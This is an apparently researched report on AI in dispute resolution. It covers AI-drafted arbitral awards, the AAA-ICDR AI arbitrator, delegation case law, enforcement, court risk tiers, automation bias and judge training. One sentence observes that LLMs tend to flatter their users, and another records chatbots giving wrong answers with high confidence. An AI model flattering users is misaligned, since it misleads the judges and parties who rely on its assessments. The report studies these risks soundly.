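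An arbitrator can have help, such as from a tribunal secretary, but parties have argued for years about when that help amounts to making the decision. In *P v Q* (2017), an English case, the chairman of a tribunal meant to ask his secretary for a reaction to a letter from one of the parties, but emailed that party's lawyers by mistake. The judge refused to remove the arbitrators, finding that asking for a secretary's opinion did not in itself show that the chairman had stopped using his own judgment. But the judge added that the safest course is to give a secretary no task that could involve expressing a view on the merits.

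An AI draft award always contains a view on the merits, so an arbitrator who asks for one has left that safe course. Whether the arbitrator has also broken the duty depends on the arbitrator's own thinking, which is hard to prove, as the most expensive arbitration dispute in history shows.

### Who wrote the Yukos awards

In 2014, three arbitrators in The Hague ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia asked the Dutch courts to annul the awards, arguing in part that the tribunal's assistant, Martin Valasek, had written much of them.

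Russia pointed out that he had recorded 40% to 70% more time than any of the arbitrators, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Challenge of the Yukos Award*. Russia argued that administrative work could not explain those hours, because two other staff members had already spent more than 5,200 hours on the proceedings. The tribunal declined to give details of his work because its deliberations were confidential. Russia treated that answer as an admission that he had taken part in the deliberations.

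Aceris Law's *The Role of the Arbitral Tribunal Assistant in the Yukos Awards* (2016) explains that The Hague District Court annulled the awards in 2016 because it found no valid arbitration agreement, and did not rule on the argument about the assistant. The Hague Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2020 and had to address that argument. By then there was linguistic evidence about who had most likely written which passages.

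The Court of Appeal held that this evidence could not settle the matter. Linguists can estimate who wrote a text, but not whether they wrote it on their own authority or on someone else's instructions and responsibility. Even if Valasek had contributed significantly to three chapters, Russia had not proved that he took part in the decisions, according to the International Bar Association's *The Yukos Appeal Decision on the Role of Arbitral Tribunal’s Secretaries*. Russia appealed to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021), which sent an allegation of fraud to another court but left the ruling on the assistant in place. Russia lost its last Dutch appeal in October 2025.

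The distinction between writing and deciding makes sense for a human assistant. Three arbitrators can agree in a meeting that a tax demand was a disguised seizure, and then ask an assistant to write that up. An arbitrator can use an LLM the same way, by reaching a decision and then instructing the tool to write it up. But if the arbitrator uploads the case file and asks for an award, there is no earlier decision to write up, and the arbitrator can only adopt or reject the tool's decision.

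The evidence could also be better than it was in Yukos, because a log of the arbitrator's prompts would show whether the arbitrator gave the AI a result or asked it for one. No analysis of writing style can show that. A tribunal might refuse to hand over the log for the same reason that the Yukos tribunal refused to describe Valasek's work.

### How the AAA-ICDR's AI arbitrator works

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) and its international division, the ICDR, launched an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025. The name is misleading, because a human arbitrator signs every award. The developers trained the system on more than 1,500 of the AAA's construction awards. It began with two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide on documents alone, and according to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator*, it now also takes commercial cases of that kind. The AAA's *AI Arbitration Explained*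 acknowledges that cases with witness testimony, several parties or large sums are unsuitable.

Both parties must agree to use the system. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) give the respondent ten business days to accept. If it refuses and the parties already have an agreement to arbitrate with the AAA, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. The claimant pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. Each side then files its arguments, evidence and legal authorities.

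| Stage | What the AI produces | What the parties can do | What the human arbitrator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Summaries of each side's claims, exhibits and authorities | Confirm or correct them | May step in to direct the AI |
| Case summary | An account of the case, the positions and issues, and a timeline | Comment on it | Reviews it with the parties' comments |
| Key issues | A summary of each issue to decide | Nothing | Reviews and edits it |
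| Analysis | An analysis of each issue | Nothing | Gives feedback |
| Award | A draft with brief reasons, and damages and costs where relevant | See only the final award | Approves, edits or rewrites it, then signs |

Letting the parties check the summary is probably the best feature of the design. Someone who knows the case and wants to win it is well placed to notice when the summary omits an important email. But a party without a lawyer may not realise which omissions matter.

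The parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award, so if the AI misreads a clause on late delivery, only the arbitrator can catch the error before the award takes effect. After that, the arbitrator may correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. Judge Neals withdrew his faulty CorMedix opinion within a day of hearing about the errors, but an arbitrator under these rules who discovered a misread clause a day after signing could not change the result.

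Under these rules, the parties also lose part of what makes arbitration attractive, because the AI selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's list. The parties don't choose someone for relevant expertise, such as knowledge of tunnels, though they can object on grounds such as bias, and the AAA will then replace the arbitrator. At launch there were fewer than ten arbitrators to choose from, according to *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Er, Smiley and colleagues, 2025). The AAA's website now names 17.

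The American Arbitration Association (AAA) states on its website that the AI tool "does not make case decisions on its own". Under the rules, however, both parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator then reviews and finalises. The launch version, *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), described the arbitrator's role as "reviewing, validating, and finalizing". The AAA added "revising as needed" in February 2026. This changed little in practice because the arbitrator could already rewrite any part of the draft, but "validating" had suggested that approval was the expected outcome.

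The arbitrator is involved before the draft exists. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the arbitrator reading the summaries and the parties' comments, then confirming the structure for the AI's legal analysis. An arbitrator who corrects the list of issues at that stage shapes the decision more than one who first sees the case once the award is drafted. But the AI still proposes an answer before the arbitrator has to commit to one, so the risk of anchoring remains considerable.

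### Does full review use up the time saved?

Lawyers raised an objection as soon as the AAA announced the system. In Er and colleagues' collection, Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath argue that arbitrators who rely on the AI without reviewing the evidence are more likely to make mistakes, while those who do review it may save little time or money. The law firm HSF Kramer similarly questions how arbitrators can check the output and still save time.

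The objection holds for reading but not for the rest of the work. An arbitrator might normally spend ten hours reading a file and six hours organising it and writing the award. If the AI does the organising and writing, and the arbitrator still reads the whole file and spends two hours checking the draft, the case takes 12 hours instead of 16, a saving of 25% with no loss of care. To save 45%, the arbitrator would have to finish in under nine hours, less than the reading alone takes.

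The AAA advertises cost savings of 35% to 45% and resolution times 20% to 25% shorter. These figures don't prove that its arbitrators skip the reading, because costs also include administration and the parties' lawyers, and the time to resolve a case depends mostly on the parties. The rules allow up to 40 business days for the respondent's answer and the main submissions, but normally only five for the award after the parties' feedback deadline. A case could finish much sooner because the parties filed quickly, even if the arbitrator spent just as long on it.

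There is also little evidence for the figures. In October 2025, before the launch, the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* cited "early testing" for savings of 20% to 25% in time and at least 35% in cost. The website now gives the same numbers as "early results". According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had not produced its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, so the numbers can hardly have come from many decided cases. Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* reports another AAA estimate, that the system would shorten a small construction case from 60–75 days to 30–45, a reduction of 40% to 50%. That is about twice the advertised time saving.

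The AAA's website doesn't report the number of completed cases, an error rate or how often arbitrators change the draft. Without these figures, nobody outside the AAA can tell whether the review works.

The American Arbitration Association answers the objection mainly by saying that the arbitrator remains responsible. Its FAQ explains that the human arbitrator must detect and correct any deficiencies, and that arbitrators receive special training in reviewing AI analyses. *The AI Arbitrator*, a commentary on its website, addresses the worry that arbitrators will simply approve the draft. The author prefers "not to be cynical" and expects arbitrators to be extra vigilant because they know they are part of an important experiment.

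That may well be true of the first 20 awards, but vigilance tends to fade after a long run of correct output. Vigilance also takes time, and the author doesn't explain where the arbitrator would find it. The AAA could make a better argument from the design. The draft award cites the record, so the arbitrator can go straight to the relevant page, and the parties have already checked the summaries for omissions. The Los Angeles trial of linked evidence offers some support for this, although a citation doesn't help a reviewer find an argument that the draft left out.

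### What the guidelines ask of arbitrators

Most arbitrators who use AI do so outside any such system, with a tool they chose themselves. Several bodies have published guidelines for them. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC), a non-profit that promotes arbitration of technology disputes, published its guidelines in 2024. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb), a professional body in London, issued a guideline in 2025, and the AAA-ICDR issued guidance in March of that year.

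| | Delegation | Verification | Telling the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIArb | Arbitrators must not give up their decision-making power to AI | Check AI information independently, and take responsibility for the whole award | Encouraged to consult the parties about using AI |
| AAA-ICDR | Arbitrators must keep their decision-making independent | Critically evaluate AI output for accuracy and reliability | Disclose AI use that materially affects the process or the reasoning |
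| SVAMC | Arbitrators must not delegate any part of their personal mandate | Don't assume that a source exists if the tool can't give a verifiable citation | No general duty, but disclose AI information from outside the record before relying on it |

All three texts agree on delegation but do not define it. An arbitrator who asks an AI whether the evidence supports a claim, reads the answer and agrees with it could therefore sincerely say they had delegated nothing. The SVAMC text is the most demanding because it adds that AI must not replace the arbitrator's independent analysis of the facts, the law and the evidence. An arbitrator who reads only an AI summary of the evidence has not done that analysis.

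The AAA-ICDR disclosure test relies on arbitrators to judge whether AI materially affected their own reasoning, but someone anchored on a draft doesn't usually notice the effect. CIArb's approach of consulting the parties beforehand avoids this problem, because the arbitrator only has to know that a tool will be used. It also lets the parties object early enough to make a difference. The drawback is that an arbitrator who must consult the parties about every search tool may prefer not to disclose any of them.

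These guidelines bind arbitrators only if the parties or the institution adopt them, or if a court treats them as evidence of good practice. That could soon change in California under SB 574, a state bill that would forbid arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. Its wording closely follows the SVAMC guidelines. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would also make arbitrators responsible for every aspect of an award, even if they used AI.

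Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concludes that the bill, as it stood early in the year, would prevent California-based arbitrations from using the AAA's AI arbitrator. The AAA's own rules call the AI's output a preliminary decision, which makes it harder for the AAA to argue that a human decides every case. By June the bill was close to enactment with the ban still in it, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026). GovBuddy's bill tracker, *SB 574*, still described it as a proposed law on 2 October 2026. Anyone planning an arbitration in California would need to check whether it has become law and in what form.

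### LaPaglia v. Valve

No court has yet ruled on what happens when an arbitrator secretly lets AI decide. In the closest case, a consumer named John LaPaglia brought antitrust and warranty claims in arbitration against Valve, a video game company, and lost. On 8 April 2025, he asked a federal court in San Diego to set the award aside, alleging that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI (LaPaglia, 2025, *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*).

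LaPaglia's evidence was circumstantial. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas and New Year period. The arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing in the past, and wanted to finish the award before a trip. The award also referred to facts that LaPaglia claimed were not in the record, about the game platform Roblox, a cloud partnership between Sony and Microsoft, and competition from Chinese games.

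According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law clerk for LaPaglia's lawyer then asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI had written the paragraph on Roblox, and it answered that the awkward phrasing and redundancy suggested AI. This answer is close to worthless as evidence, because an LLM can't reliably recognise AI text and people also write awkward, redundant paragraphs. In Yukos, a proper linguistic analysis was not enough to show who had made the decision. Producing 29 pages in 15 days also proves little, since that is about two pages a day.

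The facts from outside the record are more serious, and LaPaglia wouldn't need to prove who wrote them. If an arbitrator decides a case on material that the parties never saw, the parties lose the chance to answer it, whether the material came from ChatGPT or from the arbitrator's own reading about video games.

LaPaglia argued under the Federal Arbitration Act that the arbitrator was guilty of misconduct and had exceeded his powers. On the second ground, he pointed out that the agreement called for "a neutral arbitrator" to decide. Valve moved to dismiss, arguing that the court had no federal jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Arbitrator’s Possible AI Use Behind Motion To Vacate Video Game Award* (2025). The court dismissed the petition on procedural grounds. It made no finding that the arbitrator had used AI, and didn't decide whether doing so would have exceeded his powers or how a party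 could prove it.

Jurisdiction may often be an obstacle for people with small claims. A federal court can hear a request to set aside an award only if it has an independent basis for jurisdiction, commonly that the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. Other requests must go to a state court. Institutions are most eager to use AI in low-value disputes, so federal courts may be slow to rule on how much automation federal arbitration law permits. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) describes this as an open question.

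Unlike LaPaglia, a party to an AAA case under the AI rules would have agreed to a preliminary decision by AI. That party could hardly complain that AI was involved, and would have to show that the human review never really took place. The rules make this difficult because the parties also agree not to call the arbitrator or any AAA employee to testify. They can request case documents, but the AAA decides which ones are confidential.

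### Enforcing an AI-assisted award abroad

The winner of an international arbitration often has to collect the money in another country. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries must enforce foreign awards unless one of the grounds in Article V applies. A mistake of fact or law by the arbitrator is not one of those grounds. Four of the grounds could matter for an award that an arbitrator prepared with AI.

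Article V(1)(d), which applies when the tribunal or procedure was not what the parties agreed, is the natural ground for a claim that an arbitrator delegated the decision to AI. If the parties appointed a particular engineer and an LLM made the decision, they did not get the tribunal they agreed on. The ground would also cover an arbitrator who used AI after agreeing to a procedural order that banned it. If the parties did not agree on the point, the law of the place of arbitration applies. Richman and Sabbath mention France and the United Arab Emirates as places whose laws require a human arbitrator. But the French rule appears among the provisions on domestic arbitration, so it may not apply to an international case in Paris. A human signature would satisfy the wording of such laws, and the losing party would have to argue that the signature was a formality.

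**A party could not present its case.** Article V(1)(b) would cover an award based on facts that the AI introduced and the parties had no chance to answer, like the alleged material on Roblox. It might also cover an award by an arbitrator who read only an AI summary that left out a party's main defence. Courts usually want to see that the defect could have affected the result.

**The award goes beyond the dispute.** An award drafted by AI might include damages for a delay that neither side had complained about. Article V(1)(c) lets a court refuse to enforce that part and still enforce the rest. This ground is less useful against delegation, because an AI can stay within the issues and still make the whole decision.

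Under Article V(2)(b), a court can refuse enforcement that would violate public policy, even if no party raises the issue. Omer Er, in the same collection as Richman and Sabbath, considers such a challenge plausible if the institution isn't open about how far it used AI. However, American courts limit this ground to violations of the most basic notions of morality and justice. A decision made without any human judgment might meet that standard, but an AI draft that an arbitrator read and edited almost certainly would not.

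A party who knew about the AI use and said nothing will often lose the right to object. The party resisting enforcement must also prove the first three grounds, and so faces the same problem as in Yukos of proving what happened in private.

Under these rules, the same error has different consequences depending on how it got into the award. If an arbitrator signs an unread draft that cites an invented precedent, the losing party can argue that the arbitrator the parties chose did not make the decision. If the arbitrator reads the draft carefully, believes the precedent is real and signs, that is an ordinary mistake of law, and the award will normally stand. Automation bias produces the second kind of case, so arbitration law offers almost no remedy for it after the award.

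## Choosing which tasks to give the AI and when the judge sees its output

The law offers little help once a judge or arbitrator has believed a faulty AI draft, so a lot depends on the court's earlier decisions about which tasks the AI may do, when the judge sees its output, how the screen presents it and how much time the reviewer gets.

### Four levels of risk

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a non-profit that advises American state courts, sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It developed the levels with the Thomson Reuters Institute, part of a company that sells AI tools to courts. The table follows the AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts' *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (August 2025).

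| Risk | Examples | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Spellcheck, summaries of meetings, first drafts of emails, retrieving data from routine filings | Supervise the output (human on the loop) |
| Moderate | Legal research on a reliable platform, transcription, help with routine procedural filings | Verify citations and content (human in the loop) |
| High | Drafting a substantive opinion, predicting reoffending for bail or sentencing | Review and revise the output, and make the final decision |
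| Unacceptable | Automating decisions on imprisonment, family relations, health or housing; assessing whether a witness is credible | Make the decision without leaving it to AI, even with a human in the loop |

Six months earlier, the AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts' *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (2025) classified drafting an opinion as only a moderate risk. That older classification still appears on an undated web page from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) and in a commentary from the R Street Institute, a think tank. A court that says it follows the NCSC levels should therefore specify the version. Under the older one, a judge could treat a draft judgment much like a research memo, by verifying the citations and checking the quality.

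The newer version also classes AI use as unacceptable where even an initial draft could improperly influence the final decision, "even if subconsciously". Anchoring works in this way, and *Invisible Judgments* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026), an essay by a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, cites a study of 167 magistrate judges that found it influenced their decisions. Read literally, the clause would rule out most AI drafts of contested opinions, which the same document permits as high-risk. A court could reconcile the two by treating a draft the judge requests after deciding as high-risk and one that arrives earlier as unacceptable. This is only one possible interpretation, and the consortium doesn't offer it.

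The earlier guide recommends starting with low-risk tasks and expanding as the results come in. The pilot at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County is small, but its main task is already high-risk. In February 2026, the court gave about half a dozen civil judges a tool called Learned Hand, which summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings, the provisional decisions a judge prepares before a hearing. The tool's uses include motions for summary judgment, according to Infobae's *Jueces de Los Ángeles implementan inteligencia artificial para agilizar fallos* (2026).

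The contract, worth about $314,000, also includes a plan to test the tool in criminal, family and probate cases. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that officials would not describe in detail how they will judge whether that is safe. A court can better set those criteria before a pilot starts, when it has less reason to want a particular answer.

### Is checking quicker than doing the work?

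A risk level indicates how much harm an error could do but is a poor guide to whether a reviewer would find the error. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks where people can verify an answer faster than they could produce one. Their trial of the Default Assistant, the tool for reviewing default judgments, supports the idea. Students with the tool saved 30% to 34% of their time on the four requirements that involve searching many pages for specific facts. They saved 18% on the chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning, and 7% on proof that the debtor agreed to the debt, which is usually in one place, but these two savings could be due to chance.

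The date of a debtor's last payment passes this test easily. Finding it may require searching the whole file, but the tool can show the reviewer the sentence that gives the date as 4 December 2022, with a link to page 2 of the complaint. The reviewer can confirm this in seconds, then check that a sworn declaration supports the date and that the company sued within four years.

Summarizing a case is only partly suitable for AI. *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025) compares two summaries of testimony about curbside voting, which lets people who can't enter a polling place vote from their vehicles. The comparison followed a voting-rights trial with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. A tool called Merlin produced one summary within seconds, drawing on several witnesses and citing the record. An intern wrote the other from one witness's testimony on a single day.

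The intern wrote that the process could take more than 45 minutes, while Merlin's summary omitted how long it took. A reader could follow every link in Merlin's summary, find each statement accurate, and still not learn about the delay. The comparison is a little unfair because the two worked from different material, but other summaries have the same problem. A reader can check a summary's statements in minutes but has to read the testimony to find what it leaves out. Rodriguez cites an estimate that an experienced lawyer or paralegal summarises about 25 pages an hour, so 5,000 pages would take 200 hours.

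Rodriguez sensibly used Merlin's summary as a starting point for finding evidence. A judge saves time if the summary leads to a useful page, but still has most of the checking to do if relying on it as a complete account.

A credibility finding is a poor task for the AI because the judge cannot check the answer without doing the whole task. Suppose the sales manager testifies that her boss said he wanted "fresh blood", and he denies it. If the AI answers that he is more believable, the judge can check this only by weighing both witnesses' testimony and their reasons to lie, with the AI's answer already in mind. But the AI could list the places where each witness's testimony conflicts with the emails in the file. The judge could check those quickly and decide how much weight to give them.

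### Who goes first

If the AI drafts a ruling first, the judge reads it before taking a position. Judges in the Los Angeles pilot must review and edit tentative rulings before adopting them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, told the newspaper that even a human clerk's proposed ruling greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position. A judge outside the pilot said the AI's proposal becomes a psychological reference point even if the judge doesn't adopt it. These are opinions rather than findings from the pilot, but requiring edits does little to address the concern, because a judge can edit a draft heavily and still keep its result.

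Experiments outside law suggest that deciding first makes people more independent of AI, but has drawbacks. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to identify findings in X-rays with the help of an AI tool. In one arrangement they saw the AI's answers at the start, and in the other they had to record a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They also found it less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Answering first did not make them take longer.

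Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, including asking them to decide first. With 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing an AI answer and an explanation. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. If a court lets each judge choose when to see the AI's output, few may therefore choose the safer option of deciding first.

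Accepting fewer of the AI's answers can be a disadvantage when a question has a clear right answer. Suppose a tool gets 90 of 100 payment dates right, and deciding before seeing its answers makes reviewers five percentage points less likely to accept each one, whether right or wrong. On average, they would accept 0.5 fewer wrong dates but reject 4.5 more right ones. For such questions, showing the tool's answer immediately, along with the page it came from, is probably better. Deciding first is more valuable for a question like whether a remark shows discrimination, because the judge can't look that up and the parties are entitled to the judge's own view.

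Rodriguez wrote in *Judging AI* that he did not use generative AI to draft orders he would file, and that he tested Merlin's drafting only after publishing his own findings. But by 2026 he was telling Wu that he sometimes drafted rulings with AI after deciding how to rule.

His earlier test shows a weakness in that approach. He first asked Merlin for an opinion on whether a limit on canvassing near mail-in ballots violated free speech. It produced 12 pages, of which two or three were relevant. He then wrote much more detailed instructions, including a request for facts "showing how" the law had limited the plaintiffs' speech and voter outreach. Merlin then produced 10 pages with specific, accurate examples, such as a group that had cancelled candidate forums.

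Rodriguez acknowledges that his request had to include some judgments and assumptions. He did not ask for evidence that groups had carried on as before, and a judge who works from a draft produced this way may think the record supports the decision more strongly than it does. Deciding first protects the judge from anchoring on the AI's conclusion, but it can also lead the AI to argue only for the judge's conclusion. A judge can reduce that risk by also asking for the contrary evidence.

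It can also be unclear whether the judge's thinking came before the AI's output. Rodriguez usually begins with an AI-generated timeline, so the AI has already selected and arranged events before he decides. Dominguez Braswell argues that a ruling rests on dozens of smaller choices, such as how to frame the issue, order the events and rank the authorities. A clerk's memo contains these choices too, but an AI analysis makes them in seconds, and they are hard to see in its polished answer. She considers this far more dangerous than hallucinations.

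Her argument about AI analysis and clerks' memos also applies to summaries. A summary that opens with the sales manager's falling sales gives a different impression of the case from one that opens with the "fresh blood" remark, even if both contain the same facts.

Dominguez Braswell wants software to ask the judge to frame the issue before it shows any output, then display that framing beside the parties' own. The software could also record the judge's first inclination and show it again later. She warns that this could reinforce the inclination instead of testing it, and that the record would need the same protection as a judge's notes. A judge could try a simple version without new software by reading both sides' briefs, writing down the issue and a provisional view in a few lines, and only then opening the AI summary.

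The judge can also write the whole draft and use AI only to criticise it. Rodriguez's chambers check drafts with Clearbrief, a tool that scores how well the cited source supports each sentence. If the tool misses an error, the judge is no worse off than without it, unless the judge checked less carefully, expecting the tool to catch mistakes. A false alarm takes a few minutes to check. LLMs also tend to flatter their users, so asking for the best argument against the ruling is likely to be more useful than asking whether the draft is sound.

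This order is probably the safest for a contested ruling, but it saves the least time because the judge still reads the file and writes the reasons. Courts that buy AI to clear a backlog are therefore likely to prefer one of the other orders.

### What appears on the screen

Once the court has settled the order, it has to choose how to show the reviewer the output. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students three legal complaints to read. The students answered detailed questions about each document and rated the strength of the plaintiff's case. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with AI highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. The highlighting was darkest on the words that had most influenced the AI's summary.

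Students without AI took an average of 1,338 seconds, just over 22 minutes. Those with highlighting alone took 941 seconds, about 30% less. Summaries alone did not significantly change the time, and students who had both appeared slower than those with only highlighting.

Average accuracy ranged from 85.4% to 87.7% across the four groups, with no significant differences. However, the test could rule out only a gap of about seven percentage points or more between the best and worst groups, so highlighting might have caused a smaller loss of accuracy. The researchers also found no effect on the students' ratings of the case or on whether they read to the end.

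The result for summaries may not apply to longer ones. One of the summaries stated only that the defendant had discriminated against the plaintiff because of his race by giving him different terms of employment. That could hardly help a student find an address or a particular allegation, so a two-page summary might do better.

Nielsen and colleagues also chose only documents for which two attorneys had rated the AI summary fit to publish, so the experiment can't show what happens when highlighting draws attention to the wrong passages. In a companion study, highlighting did not change how students divided their time between sections of a document, which is some evidence that it doesn't stop people reading the rest.

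Readers may rely on a written explanation instead of checking the source, whereas highlighting sends them back to it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Worledge and colleagues cite that study as one reason for building a tool that quotes evidence. They also cite research suggesting that explanations can reduce over-reliance when people can use them to verify the answer.

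If the screen shows only that a claim is in time because the debtor paid recently, the reviewer can only judge whether that is plausible. If it also quotes the payment date and gives the page, the reviewer can check whether the page supports it. The company Learned Hand advertises that its tool links all outputs to the case file, but a link helps only if the judge follows it, and a quotation beside the answer takes less effort to check.

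The Los Angeles trial compared using the tool with using no tool, and the tool showed a written explanation as well as quotations. The trial therefore doesn't prove that the quotations reduce over-reliance. To separate the two effects, researchers would need another group that saw the explanation without the quotations.

Quotations also don't show which pages the AI missed. For each question, the Default Assistant retrieves four or ten pages from a file that averages about 55. The researchers rarely saw it miss relevant pages during development, but a bank statement it didn't retrieve might show that the last payment was earlier, which would make the claim too late. If the screen listed the pages retrieved, the reviewer would at least know which ones the tool had not examined.

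### What careful review costs in staff time

A good display still takes time to read. At about four minutes each, the 30,000 default judgment requests that the Los Angeles court can receive in a year take:

30,000 × 4 minutes = 120,000 minutes = 2,000 hours

The table compares this with the ten-minute limit in the students' trial and the 14.1 minutes that research assistants spent on each case in the audit. The staff figures assume one person can do 1,500 hours of review a year, after leave, meetings and other duties.

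| Time per request | Hours a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2,000 | 1.3 |
| 10 minutes | 5,000 | 3.3 |
| 14.1 minutes | 7,050 | 4.7 |

If the court promised ten minutes per request without adding staff, it would have time for only 12,000 of the 30,000. It could hire two more reviewers, leave the other 18,000 waiting, or break the promise. Breaking the promise would be the easiest to overlook, because a rushed approval looks the same on the docket as a careful one.

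AI reduces the time a review takes, but it is hard to tell by how much. The 26% saving from the students' trial would cut a ten-minute review to 7.4 minutes, for a total of 3,700 hours a year, which is still 85% more than the court spends now.

The students' recorded times are more encouraging. With the tool, they spent about 37 seconds on each of seven requirements, or 4.3 minutes per case. At that speed, 30,000 requests would take just over 2,100 hours, close to the present total. But the students didn't have to deal with the defects they found, and the audit suggests that court staff would find many. Stanford University (2026) reports that its researchers are piloting and evaluating the tool, and their evaluation may provide better figures.

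A court could also have staff spend more time on the requests the AI flags. If the AI flagged one request in five, and staff spent 14 minutes on each of those and four on each of the rest, the total would be 3,000 hours, which is 4,000 fewer than if every request got 14 minutes. But staff would spend only four minutes on requests with defects the AI failed to flag.

Any such calculation also has to reflect changes in the caseload. Debt collection filings in Los Angeles are rising, and Worledge and colleagues note that debt buyers may use AI to file even more. If requests rose to 45,000 and staff hours stayed the same, staff would have two minutes and 40 seconds for each request. Keeping the present four minutes would take another 1,000 hours a year.

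## Training judges and arbitrators in technical literacy and bias recognition

More time for review helps only if reviewers know what to look for. Training is the usual remedy, and courts in the EU already have a duty to support their staff's AI literacy. But a judge can attend a good lecture on LLMs and still accept a wrong filing deadline from one an hour later, because knowing that these tools make mistakes isn't enough to spot them.

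### What a course should teach

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists two possible remedies for automation bias: giving people accurate expectations of how a system performs, and addressing the mental shortcuts that lead them to defer to it. Judges also need to notice when an output is slanted against one side, and training needs a separate exercise for each of these aims.

| Aim | What to teach | Exercise | Sign that it worked |
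|---|---|---|---|
| Know how the tool writes and fails | It produces likely text, and can misread sources even when it searches a database | Predict which of ten questions the tool will get wrong, then check | The predictions beat guesswork |
| Recognise bias in the output | Wording, order and omissions can favour one side | Change a legally irrelevant detail and compare the answers | The judge can name the slanted sentence and the evidence that corrects it |
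| Recognise one's own tendency to defer | Automation bias and anchoring | Review a file that includes wrong AI answers, then see one's own results | The judge rejects more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones |

An LLM writes by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of the text so far, and nothing in that process checks whether a cited case exists. Judges need to know which questions the tool is likely to get wrong, but they don't need the mathematics behind it. Their training could start with questions about recently changed law.

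*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer chatbots on 60 problems in Indian contract law. ChatGPT answered all 20 problems on the formation of contracts correctly. On ten problems about court orders to perform a contract, an area of law changed by a 2018 amendment, ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. The tools may have been trained on far more judgments from before the amendment than after it, although the researchers could not inspect them to confirm this.

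Each chatbot also had to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong answer with a rating of 9 or 10 on 19 of the 60 problems, and ChatGPT did so on four. The chatbots were told to answer as a senior jurist and give a definitive verdict, which may have inflated the ratings. Even so, a judge will learn little from asking a chatbot how confident it is.

Test scores can mislead too. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that most people can't interpret a benchmark score and suggests plain summaries of expected performance. A court might tell staff, for example, that the tool found 19 of 20 payment dates in local files but only 12 of 20 gaps in the ownership of a debt.

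To look for bias in the output, a judge can ask for the same summary twice, changing one legally irrelevant detail. In the sales manager's case, the judge could change her name to one that suggests a different ethnic background, but not her age from 58 to 38, because that would change the claim itself. LLMs often word the same answer differently between runs, so the judge should run each version several times before attributing a difference to the name. The judge can also ask for the summary once as the employer's lawyer and once as hers, and see which facts appear in only one version.

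Research on doctors suggests that experience only partly protects judges from deferring to a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

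### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

The largest test of AI training for judges took place in Pakistan's trial courts. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report on 1,559 volunteers, about half of the country's trial judges. The researchers worked with the Federal Judicial Academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, and cites the passages it finds in footnotes. They randomly assigned the judges to three groups.

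| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Prompts compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work | About 212 more |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | About 25 more |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | – |

The first group is so large because the Academy asked for more places on the targeted course, which was in high demand. Each course had six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom, five assignments and a final project. In the targeted course, judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and repeatedly checked its answers against the sources. The lecturer warned them that legal questions not tied to a particular law or precedent are especially likely to produce hallucinations. The generic course covered research websites, machine learning and bias in AI, but did not teach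 judges how to use JudgeGPT.

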